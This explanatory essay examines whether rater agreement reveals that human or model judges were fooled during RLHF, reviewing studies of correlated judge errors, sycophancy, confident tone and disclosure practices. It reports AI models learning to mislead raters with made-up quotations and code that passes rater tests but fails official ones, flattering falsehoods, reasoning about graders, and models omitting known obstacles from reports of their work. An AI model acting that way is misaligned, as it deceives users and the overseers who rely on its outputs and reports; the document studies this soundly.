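Raters who judge a chatbot's response all read the same text, and they probably use many of the same cues. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which several people looking for names in text overlooked the same difficult ones. In Wen and colleagues' study, people's verdicts on AI-written programs correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program worked. If their mistakes had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The large difference suggests that the programs themselves led people to the same wrong conclusions.

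Language models that act as judges share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, against about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of votes:

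effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene over majority voting when judges have different patterns of error. Kohli's judges evidently didn't differ enough for it to help much. On the main dataset, Dawid-Skene was 70.7 percent accurate, compared with 72.0 percent for a simple majority. On three other datasets, it was between 0.1 percentage points worse and 0.8 points better.

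Kohli also estimates that ten people provide four to six effective votes, which would make human panels considerably more independent. I don't put much weight on this estimate, because the reference answers were the majority view of the same people. If most of them misread a sentence the same way, the calculation counts them as correct.

Having more people check a label also helps less when they share the same errors. Suppose a developer believes that reviewers are 80 percent accurate. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the label is right by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and five approvals take even odds to 1,024 to 1. But if a response's length sways reviewers so strongly that they approve the label equally often whether it is right or wrong, the five approvals are no evidence that it is right. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a system that assumes independence can therefore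 become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their alternative tracks both explanations for the approvals, a correct label and a shared bias, and may ask for a fresh label or a final ruling instead of another review. But the method requires knowing beforehand how the bias affects reviewers, and a developer would normally need reference answers to find that out.

### What a second rater pool adds

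If experts notice flaws that crowdworkers miss, the two groups will disagree more with each other than they do among themselves. Let *t*c be the chance that a crowdworker picks the wrong response and *t*e the chance that an expert does. The algebra is tidy:

(crowd agreement + expert agreement) / 2 − agreement between the pools = average of (*t*c − *t*e)²

We can call the left side the expert-crowd gap. It is zero if the two pools are equally likely to be wrong on each comparison, however noisy they both are.

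Experts who are wrong 10 percent of the time on every item would agree with one another 82 percent of the time, the same rate that the crowdworkers' agreement rose to. But the experts would agree with those crowdworkers only 63 percent of the time, a gap of 19 points that neither pool's own agreement rate shows.

Under a version of the formula for four options, the rates that Ziegler and colleagues reported for Reddit summaries (46 percent among raters, 61 percent between authors and 38 percent across the two groups) give a gap of 15.5 points, with a margin of roughly 6. For cheerful continuations, the gap is 6 points, about the size of its margin. Comparing only the 46 and 38 percent understates the mismatch on summaries, because the authors agreed with each other far more often than the raters did. The 15.5-point gap lends some support to the researchers' suspicion that the raters were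 judging something different.

A gap doesn't show which pool is wrong. If the experts had been fooled on 30 percent of comparisons and the crowdworkers had not, all three agreement rates in the example would be unchanged. To conclude that the crowdworkers were fooled, we need a separate reason to trust the experts, such as their knowledge of the subject or the time they spent. The gap may also come from a difference in taste. If expert programmers prefer terse code and beginners prefer code with comments, the two pools will disagree even if nobody was fooled.

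Liu and colleagues argue that differences of this kind make experts a poor standard for monitoring individual raters, and suggest checking whether raters give the same answer when they see a comparison again. Such a check should catch people who click at random, but it won't catch someone who is fooled by the same response both times.

If there is no gap, the result is even harder to interpret, because experts may share the crowd's mistakes. If both pools are wrong nine times in ten on the same 30 percent of comparisons, all three rates are 82 percent. Experts are most likely to share the crowd's mistakes when finding the flaw takes something other than knowledge, such as running the program or opening the cited source, and they don't do it either. Training raters to match the researchers' own judgments, as Stiennon and colleagues did, should also shrink the gap, whether or not the researchers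 are right.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes, at least among language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller models that were right about two-thirds of the time. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers couldn't explain why, and adjusting for how hard the smaller models found each pair made almost no difference.

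Human experts may not behave like this, but the result is a reason not to treat their unanimity as proof. The errors of the strongest models and the smaller ones had a correlation of only 0.07, so a second pool of judges seems most useful when it works differently from the first. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of examples with trusted answers, which would reveal a mistake even if every judge made it.

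## What do experiments with known right answers show?

When researchers know which responses are wrong, they can count how often raters approve them. Wen and colleagues did this before and after RLHF, and the false approval rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points in all three setups. By a rough calculation, agreement between raters on the wrong responses would have gone up in two setups and down in the third, so it would have been a poor warning of this rise. Other researchers have tested whether raters miss errors in confident prose, prefer a falsehood to a correction, or change their minds once they learn more.

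### Raters before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with reference answers. In question answering, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined the right answer. In programming, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. Problems had about 34 tests on average.

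The models were small ones from 2023, Llama-2-7B for question answering and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. The researchers trained each to imitate good examples and then applied RLHF, using three different rewards:

- a task-specific reward model for question answering, trained on people's verdicts about earlier arguments of the same kind
- a general reward model for question answering, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' responses to their own prompts
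- a simple rule for programming, which rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests

The rule stood in for human judgment. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they would probably approve a program that passed two simple tests.

For question answering, the researchers hired 45 people on Upwork, a freelancing site, and kept 35 after a training round, dropping those with very low accuracy and especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10, dropping those who were careless or submitted verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's. Raters had three minutes to judge an argument, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They did not know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

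Raters gave their confidence that a response was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and anything above 50 counted as approval. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on an argument and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, they earned between $1 for being wrong with full confidence and $9 for being right with full confidence. The program payments also rewarded overstating confidence, because a rater with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence and only $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

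| Setup | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setup, but the models' correctness barely changed. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they compare wrong responses to the same questions.

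In the first row, raters ended up wrong more often than right. Estimates of accuracy from agreement usually rest on the assumption that raters do better than chance, and here that assumption would have failed. (The error rate may be somewhat inflated, because a rater who was unsure about a correct answer counted as wrong.)

The false approval rates come from roughly 100 questions per setup. If each response received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase is about 13 points, and all three increases are larger than that. A few gullible raters don't explain the result, since between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after RLHF. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either. Raters used their full three minutes on arguments from both models, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests,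 with more variety.

Raters also explained their verdicts, which gives some idea of what went wrong. Before RLHF, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, starting with one option and ending with the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more coherent and its made-up evidence more convincing. In one case it made up quotations full of economic statistics about open-access journals, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to approve.

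On programming tasks, wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while wrong programs from after RLHF could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one pair, the later program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8 percent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier program. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters struggled to read them and relied on testing instead.

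### What agreement would have looked like

The programming verdicts suggest that agreement is a poor guide to correctness. They correlated more closely with one another (0.63) than with whether the program worked, as measured by the full set of tests (0.49). Even the rule based on the two easiest tests predicted the verdicts better than the full set did (0.59).

When two raters give yes-or-no verdicts and approve equally often, the correlation between them equals Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0.63 is well above the roughly 0.45 that InstructGPT's agreement rate implies. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but anyone judging these raters by agreement alone would have thought they were good.

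Wen and colleagues did not calculate how often raters agreed about wrong responses. The false approval rates allow an estimate, which is a calculation for this reference and not a result of the paper. Suppose that every wrong response in a setup is equally hard to catch and that raters judge independently. The earlier formula for two raters' agreement then applies, with the false approval rate *f* as the chance that a rater is wrong:

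agreement on wrong responses = *f*² + (1 − *f*)²

| Setup | Implied agreement before RLHF | Implied agreement after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 52% | 55% |
| Question answering, general reward model | 50% | 58% |
| Programming | 58% | 50% |

Agreement is lowest when a wrong response fools half the raters. In programming, most raters caught the errors before RLHF, and afterward they were almost evenly split. In question answering, they were nearly evenly split before RLHF and then moved toward agreeing on the wrong verdict. A developer who treated falling agreement as a warning would have investigated the programming data and felt reassured about question answering, where raters approved even more of the wrong responses.

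Real errors are not equally hard to catch, and the differences raise agreement. If *r* is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on wrong responses, the formula becomes

agreement on wrong responses = 1 − 2*f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)

The changes keep their direction as long as *r* stays the same. But if *r* for programming was zero before RLHF and more than about 0.17 afterward, agreement would have risen there too. A published agreement rate would also include correct responses, which could raise or lower it.

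### Was the training setup at fault?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these experiments and found that the question-answering model saw only the opening of each passage during RLHF. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw no passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only favor arguments that sounded right. When they repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

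They then fixed the setup for the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not come back. The older model or the original prompts must therefore have contributed to that pattern along with the missing text.

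The programming setup had milder versions of the same problem. The training code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (short pieces of text). Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They did not retrain the programming model.

An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

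The second argument has some force, since raters often do judge claims they haven't checked. The first is weaker, because a model that isn't given the relevant part of a story can't learn to answer questions about it, however common the practice is. Chandna and colleagues seem right that the experiment shows little about how much a well-run RLHF project would mislead people. They dispute only the size of the effect, not whether RLHF creates an incentive to mislead.

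But their criticism is about why the model produced misleading responses. The raters had the full passage, or a tool for running the code, and they still approved more wrong responses after RLHF. Whether a bug or ordinary training produced the responses that fooled them, the cause doesn't matter much when asking if agreement can reveal that raters were fooled. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their work doesn't show how often people would approve wrong answers from the model trained with their fixes.

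For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true reward, which depended only on whether the answer or program was correct, and had people judge 160 of the original 250 questions. The false approval rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. In question answering, this was partly because the arguments were unconvincing and left raters unsure, which did not count as approval.

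Critics also commonly object to the time limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or close to 4,000 words, and few people can read that in three minutes. Wen and colleagues respond that much crowdsourced feedback comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on a judgment. The limits were the same before and after RLHF, so they can't explain the increase on their own, although raters with an hour per passage might well have caught most of the new errors. The simulated reward for programming is less of a concern, because it matched raters' verdicts almost as closely as another rater did.

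The results are less informative about current models, which are far more capable than the two that Wen and colleagues trained. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to notice.

### Confident wording

Raters can miss an error because of the tone around it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves as a reference.

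| Tone | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors | Most errors the crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the crowdworkers' figure divided by the authors'. This counts every error the crowdworkers flagged as real, so the true shares are probably lower.

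The sample included only about 60 responses in each tone, so the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent is about two responses, which is not good evidence that assertive responses contain more errors. But the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 percent is far too large to be a sampling accident. The authors acknowledge that they were not neutral judges, since they knew what they were testing. Still, if the crowdworkers were right, the authors must have imagined most of the errors they found.

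In an earlier experiment without the tone instructions, Gwet's AC1 for factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good agreement. Two people who each flagged 16 percent of responses at random would also score about 0.64, because AC1 gives a lot of credit for agreeing that most responses are fine. The comparison with the authors' own labels shows how many errors the crowdworkers missed, and that they missed more when the response sounded confident.

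This could affect training, because crowdworkers tended to give more assertive responses higher scores for overall quality (the correlation was 0.68). At a given level of quality, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was also more assertive than the other models tested. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, but it comes from only one model, and something other than RLHF may explain the difference.

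*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compares a model before and after RLHF, reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. But misleading language also increased. On questions testing political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8 percent, empty rhetoric by 6.1 percent, unverified claims by 4.2 percent, and true statements used to mislead by 4.1 percent. These averages show that satisfaction can rise while honesty declines, but they don't show that the misleading passages caused the high ratings.

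### Flattering falsehoods

A rater may also be fooled by a response that agrees with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. For each one, a language model wrote a response that corrected the user and explained why, and another that defended the misconception. For the second response, the researchers told the model to deceive people subtly and picked the most promising of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers then chose between the two responses without looking anything up.

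The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the falsehood to the explained correction 45 percent of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it preferred the falsehood to a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right," 95 percent of the time. The 45 percent figure is more worrying, since a person might rate a one-line denial poorly for saying so little, without believing the falsehood.

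This design has an advantage over asking users to rate replies to their own messages. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconception, so a response that agreed with it did not flatter them. If they chose that response, they probably found it convincing. Because the correct answer is known, a four-to-one vote for the falsehood also counts as a shared error.

However, the reference answers are imperfect. The list of misconceptions includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which a well-informed rater might defend. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the listed misconceptions may be true and recommend a larger, more thoroughly checked set.

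They also analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data, using GPT-4 to describe how the responses differed. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. The effects were modest, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

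In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
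|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which makes it less likely that raters simply reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the problem is limited to certain kinds of claims and ways of collecting data.

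Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception. Its voters favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Unlike Sharma's crowdworkers, these voters had written the prompts themselves. A voter who wrote that a friend deserved to be insulted may have known that the chatbot was humoring them and enjoyed it anyway. Training on that vote would teach a model a bad habit, but the voter would not have been fooled. The labels also came from a language model, although those for inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on 92 percent of 299 test examples.

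### Pointing out the flaw

The most direct way to find out whether a flaw fooled a rater is to show them the flaw and ask again.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. This worked for summaries written by models and by people, including some that people had written to mislead.

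Suppose 100 raters prefer the program that fails to sort its list, then read a critique showing that it returns 2 for the list 9, 2, 5. If 70 of them switch to the other program, those 70 had probably been fooled. The other 30 may have known about the bug and liked the explanation anyway, or may not have understood the critique. The original vote could not have separated the two groups because all 100 raters voted the same way.

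In this test, a persuasive but false critique could lead raters to abandon a correct choice, so researchers need to check the critiques or include some false ones to measure how often they mislead people. Critiques also miss flaws. Saunders and colleagues found signs that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques, so the number of raters who change their minds likely understates how many were fooled. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own summaries were harder to critique.

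McAleese and colleagues applied critiques to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Wen and colleagues note that most research on helping raters has not been tested on subtle, misleading errors, and name Saunders's work as an exception. They also report that a detector that reads a model's internal activity, which had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model trained to sabotage code, was little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF experiment. How well raters catch errors that researchers plant on purpose might likewise be a poor guide to how well they catch errors that arise in training.

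Some flaws are easy to check without a critique. Bai and colleagues remarked that Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with dead links, which a single click would have exposed. We can't tell from this remark how often this happened, or whether the crowdworkers would have cared, but a program could open every link in a dataset and count how often the preferred response contained a dead one.

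### Rating the same advice twice

For some responses, raters can't check a claim when they rate it but later find out whether it was true. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simulated online shop. Participants shopped for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but they couldn't see the product's features and had to ask a chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

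The 200 participants used one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. One version was trained on feedback given right after the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF. The other was trained on "hindsight feedback", which was given after a simulation of what happened next.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
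| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision to the buyer | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The value in the last row is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the highest possible value is 1.

Participants' first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, even though one chatbot left them much worse off. The ratings of the worse chatbot were also slightly less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.94 compared with 1.05. A check on how consistently people rated the chatbots would therefore have missed the problem, which showed up only in the second rating, and might even have made the misleading chatbot look better.

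A buyer could give a lower second rating without having been fooled. The chatbot's answers sometimes expressed uncertainty about a feature, and a buyer who knowingly took a chance could have been unlucky. But luck is unlikely to explain the large difference between the two chatbots, because the researchers assigned participants at random and used the same ten shopping scenarios for both. In one example from the paper, a model trained on immediate feedback wrongly described two televisions as having 8K resolution, while a model trained with hindsight replied that none of the options had it.

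A larger language model simulating the customer provided the feedback used to train both versions. The experiment therefore shows that people can be satisfied with misleading advice until they see the result, but it doesn't show that feedback from real customers would train a chatbot to give such advice.

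## What do developers disclose today?

OpenAI does not report an agreement rate, the number of raters per comparison or a false approval rate in the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) or in its public summary of the data behind that model. Anthropic confirms that people still choose between its models' responses, but its statement about these raters covers their pay and working conditions, not the quality of their judgments. Academic papers disclose more, but a large audit found a measure of agreement for only about 40 percent of annotation tasks.

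### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

A system card is the report on capabilities and safety that a company publishes with a new model. GPT-6 Astra's card, from September 2026, has a three-paragraph section on data and training. In that section, OpenAI writes that it used diverse, filtered datasets and taught the model, through reinforcement learning, to reason before answering, but it doesn't mention raters or preference data. In the overview, OpenAI attributes some of the model's better behavior to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but the training section doesn't explain whether people, other models or automatic tests do the grading.

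The card is far more precise about tests of the finished model. For example, OpenAI reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. The company can clearly publish detailed statistics and correct them when needed.

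OpenAI also has a section on "metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, rather than only about the task. A model that thinks about its graders may have more chances to exploit their mistakes, so it would be useful to know how often graders are wrong.

This matters for newer models too, because OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The finding is in the next system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Suppose a model repairs nine of ten faults in a program and describes only those nine. Two raters who rely on the description may both approve the work.

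EU law requires a separate document about training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and follows an official template. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, conversations from products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models. Under "other sources", OpenAI adds that it and its vendors create data, and that experienced professionals helped it represent real office work. OpenAI doesn't say whether these professionals wrote examples, judged responses or both.

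The template has no field for rater agreement or rater quality. Its data processing section covers copyright and illegal content and has an optional box for other information, where OpenAI entered "N/A". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 follows the same template, so it has no field for an agreement rate either.

Anthropic is more direct about using raters. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, reproduces a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card in which Anthropic writes that workers on data platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic promises to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing. Anthropic doesn't say in the passage how many people judge each comparison or how often they agree.

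Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each have a short section on crowd workers. In the Opus 5 card, the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all begin on page 10. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, who reviews each new card, found no meaningful differences between the training summary for the company's November 2026 models and earlier ones. Anthropic's practice therefore seems settled.

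Some preference data come from users instead of paid raters. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router, a program that chooses which model should answer a message. OpenAI trains the router on signals that include when users switch models and how often they prefer one response to another. Normally only one person sees each conversation, so there is no second judgment to compare with the first.

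Open releases contain much more. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA published the comparisons themselves, the rating scale, the number of raters per comparison and the filtering rules. It also published a kappa, but only the one calculated after filtering. Open releases can still leave out ratings that a reader would need, as NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer2 did.

Developers can also publish such details for commercial products. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta disclosed how many raters judged each pair of its chat characters' responses.

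### How often academic papers report agreement

Academic researchers have to describe their methods to reviewers, so their papers give some idea of what people report when someone checks. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The papers appeared between 2018 and 2025 in the conference proceedings and journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

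The researchers counted tasks instead of papers, because one paper might use crowdworkers to label insults and experts to judge a model's translations. In about 13 percent of the 2,667 tasks they found, people compared or ranked items, as they do to produce preference data. The rest included labeling, scoring and writing text. The count does not cover the data that companies collect privately to train their products.

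A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the papers and recorded 26 kinds of information about each task. To test it, the researchers prepared reference answers for 72 tasks in 41 other papers. At least two people read each paper and discussed their disagreements or brought in a third person. Across all categories, the model matched the reference answers 79.9 percent of the time, about as often as two readers had matched each other before discussion (79.2 percent).

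Kunilovskaya and colleagues then gave each task a reporting score:

reporting score = number of applicable details that the paper reports / number of details that apply

A task with one rater per item doesn't lose points for having no agreement rate. Reporting raters' age or political views counts only for subjects such as hate speech, where they could affect the judgments. Every detail has the same weight, so if 12 details apply to a task and the paper reports all of them except agreement, it still scores 92 percent.

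Papers usually described how the researchers found their raters (90.4 percent of tasks), how expert the raters were (86.5 percent) and how many items they judged (86.0 percent). They gave much less information about the quality of the raters' work. The table shows how reporting changed, using percentages calculated from the audit's counts.

| What the paper reported | Tasks in 2018–2021 | Tasks in 2022–2025 |
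|---|---|---|
| Any measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |
| Number of raters per item | 69% | 63% |
| Total number of raters | 49% | 68% |
| Training for raters | 13% | 21% |
| Guidelines that others could reuse | 20% | 40% |
| Filtering after collection | 28% | 24% |
| A way to settle disagreements | 23% | 24% |
| Whether raters received pay | 37% | 63% |

Reporting on pay improved by 26 percentage points, and reporting on agreement by less than 8. Reporting on the number of raters per item became slightly less common, although an agreement rate is hard to interpret without that number. Anthropic's passage on crowd workers also has more about the treatment of raters than about their judgments. Both kinds of information are worth having, but information about pay doesn't show whether the raters noticed a bug.

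Over the whole period, papers named a measure of agreement for 1,062 tasks, or about 40 percent. That understates how often researchers reported agreement when they could, because the full set of tasks includes 303 in which people wrote text instead of judging it. The audit did not expect an agreement rate for those, and excluding them raises the share to about 45 percent. Excluding labeling tasks with only one rater per item would raise it further, but the published totals don't show how many there were.

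Two sets of figures in the audit's detailed results are easy to misread. The first gives the share with no agreement measure as 55.7 percent for the earlier period and 48.3 percent for the later one, but it counts a task twice if its paper used two measures. When each task is counted once, the shares are 65.5 and 58.0 percent. The second lists a numerical agreement value for over 99 percent of tasks, which can't be right when 60 percent have no measure. Kunilovskaya and colleagues themselves conclude that papers often omit these values.

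The language model also made some errors in extraction. It correctly identified the agreement measure for 84 percent of the test tasks and its value for 75 percent. Two people reading the same papers had agreed on the measure 89 percent of the time and on the value 93 percent. Because the model was tested on only 64 tasks, the 75 percent figure has a margin of error of about 11 points.

The papers that report agreement use different measures. Fleiss' kappa appears for 388 tasks, Krippendorff's alpha for 357, Cohen's kappa for 347 and a plain percentage for 161. Papers described filtering after collection for only a quarter of all tasks, so a reader who sees a kappa of 0.8 may be unable to tell whether it describes the raters' original judgments or only those kept after filtering. Kunilovskaya and colleagues rightly caution that researchers may have followed practices they didn't report.

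### Did a checklist help?

The average reporting score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022, the ACL introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted separate trends to the scores before and after the checklist. Scores rose modestly in 2022 and kept rising, but more slowly than before the checklist. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist caused a large immediate improvement.

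They suggest that authors had already begun to report more, partly because another major conference, NeurIPS, introduced a similar checklist in 2021. The comparison also assumes that scores would otherwise have kept rising at their earlier pace. The data cover only four years before the checklist, and early gains may have been the easiest to make, so the slower growth afterward is not good evidence that the checklist failed. Scores at the three largest conferences did become more alike.

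Another possible explanation for the slowdown is that the mix of tasks changed. The number of tasks in which people judged model output rose from 380 in the first four years to 1,043 in the next four, and papers consistently report fewer details about these tasks than about dataset creation. But scores leveled off at about the same time for both kinds of task, so this change can't explain all of the slowdown.

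Model evaluations lacked details about recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than datasets did. This gap is a concern because someone who downloads a dataset can sometimes inspect the individual labels, whereas readers often see only a single percentage for a claim that people preferred one model to another.

The audit's sample probably makes the field's reporting look somewhat better than it is. The researchers found papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation", and authors who mention raters there may also describe them more fully. A random sample of 3,000 papers, of which 1,085 involved human annotation, gave broadly similar results. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average difference was 5.2 percentage points, though a few differences reached 16 to 18 points.

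### What outside rules ask for

The EU's public summary covers where training data came from, and in particular whether the developer respected copyright. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, comes closer to addressing the quality of ratings. In its Model Documentation Form, as published in July 2025, developers describe how they obtained and selected their data, including the methods and resources they used to annotate it. A developer could include the number of raters per comparison and their agreement rate, but the form doesn't require either. Regulators can request the completed form, but the developer doesn't have to publish it.

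California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. As enacted, the law requires the summary to cover matters such as the sources of the data, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. For labeled data, developers have to describe the types of labels. A company could comply by stating that its labels record which of two responses a person preferred, without disclosing how often a second person preferred the other one.

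The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard researchers created to compare developers' disclosures, has covered raters mainly as workers. Its first edition, in 2023, had seven indicators on data labor, including wages, location, instructions and legal protections. The instructions would help a reader interpret an agreement rate, but none of the seven indicators included the rate itself.

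### Why a company might not publish

Trade secrecy is a plausible reason for a company to withhold its rating instructions, its vendors and the mix of tasks it pays for, since these could all help a competitor. An overall agreement rate reveals much less. OpenAI published two such rates for InstructGPT, along with the cutoff in its screening test, without having to release its customers' prompts. NVIDIA has since released whole datasets, although it mainly sells chips and has less to lose if other companies train better models.

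A company may also worry that people will misread its agreement rate. Anthropic called its 63 percent agreement poor in 2022, although the data turned out to be useful. Readers would likely take a headline such as "raters disagree a third of the time" for an error rate. Withholding the rate doesn't correct that misunderstanding, and a developer could publish the rate with an explanation.

Developers may say little about their raters more because nobody has asked than because the information is commercially sensitive. In its EU summary, OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic training data. That information is commercially relevant too, but the template has a field for it. OpenAI left blank the optional box where it could have described its raters. This is only one document, but it is consistent with the idea that companies disclose details when a form has a specific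 field for them and otherwise leave them out.

A more practical objection is that many comparisons have only one rater, so developers can't calculate an agreement rate for them. A developer with a fixed budget can often train a better reward model by collecting one judgment on each of 100,000 comparisons than by collecting two on each of 50,000.

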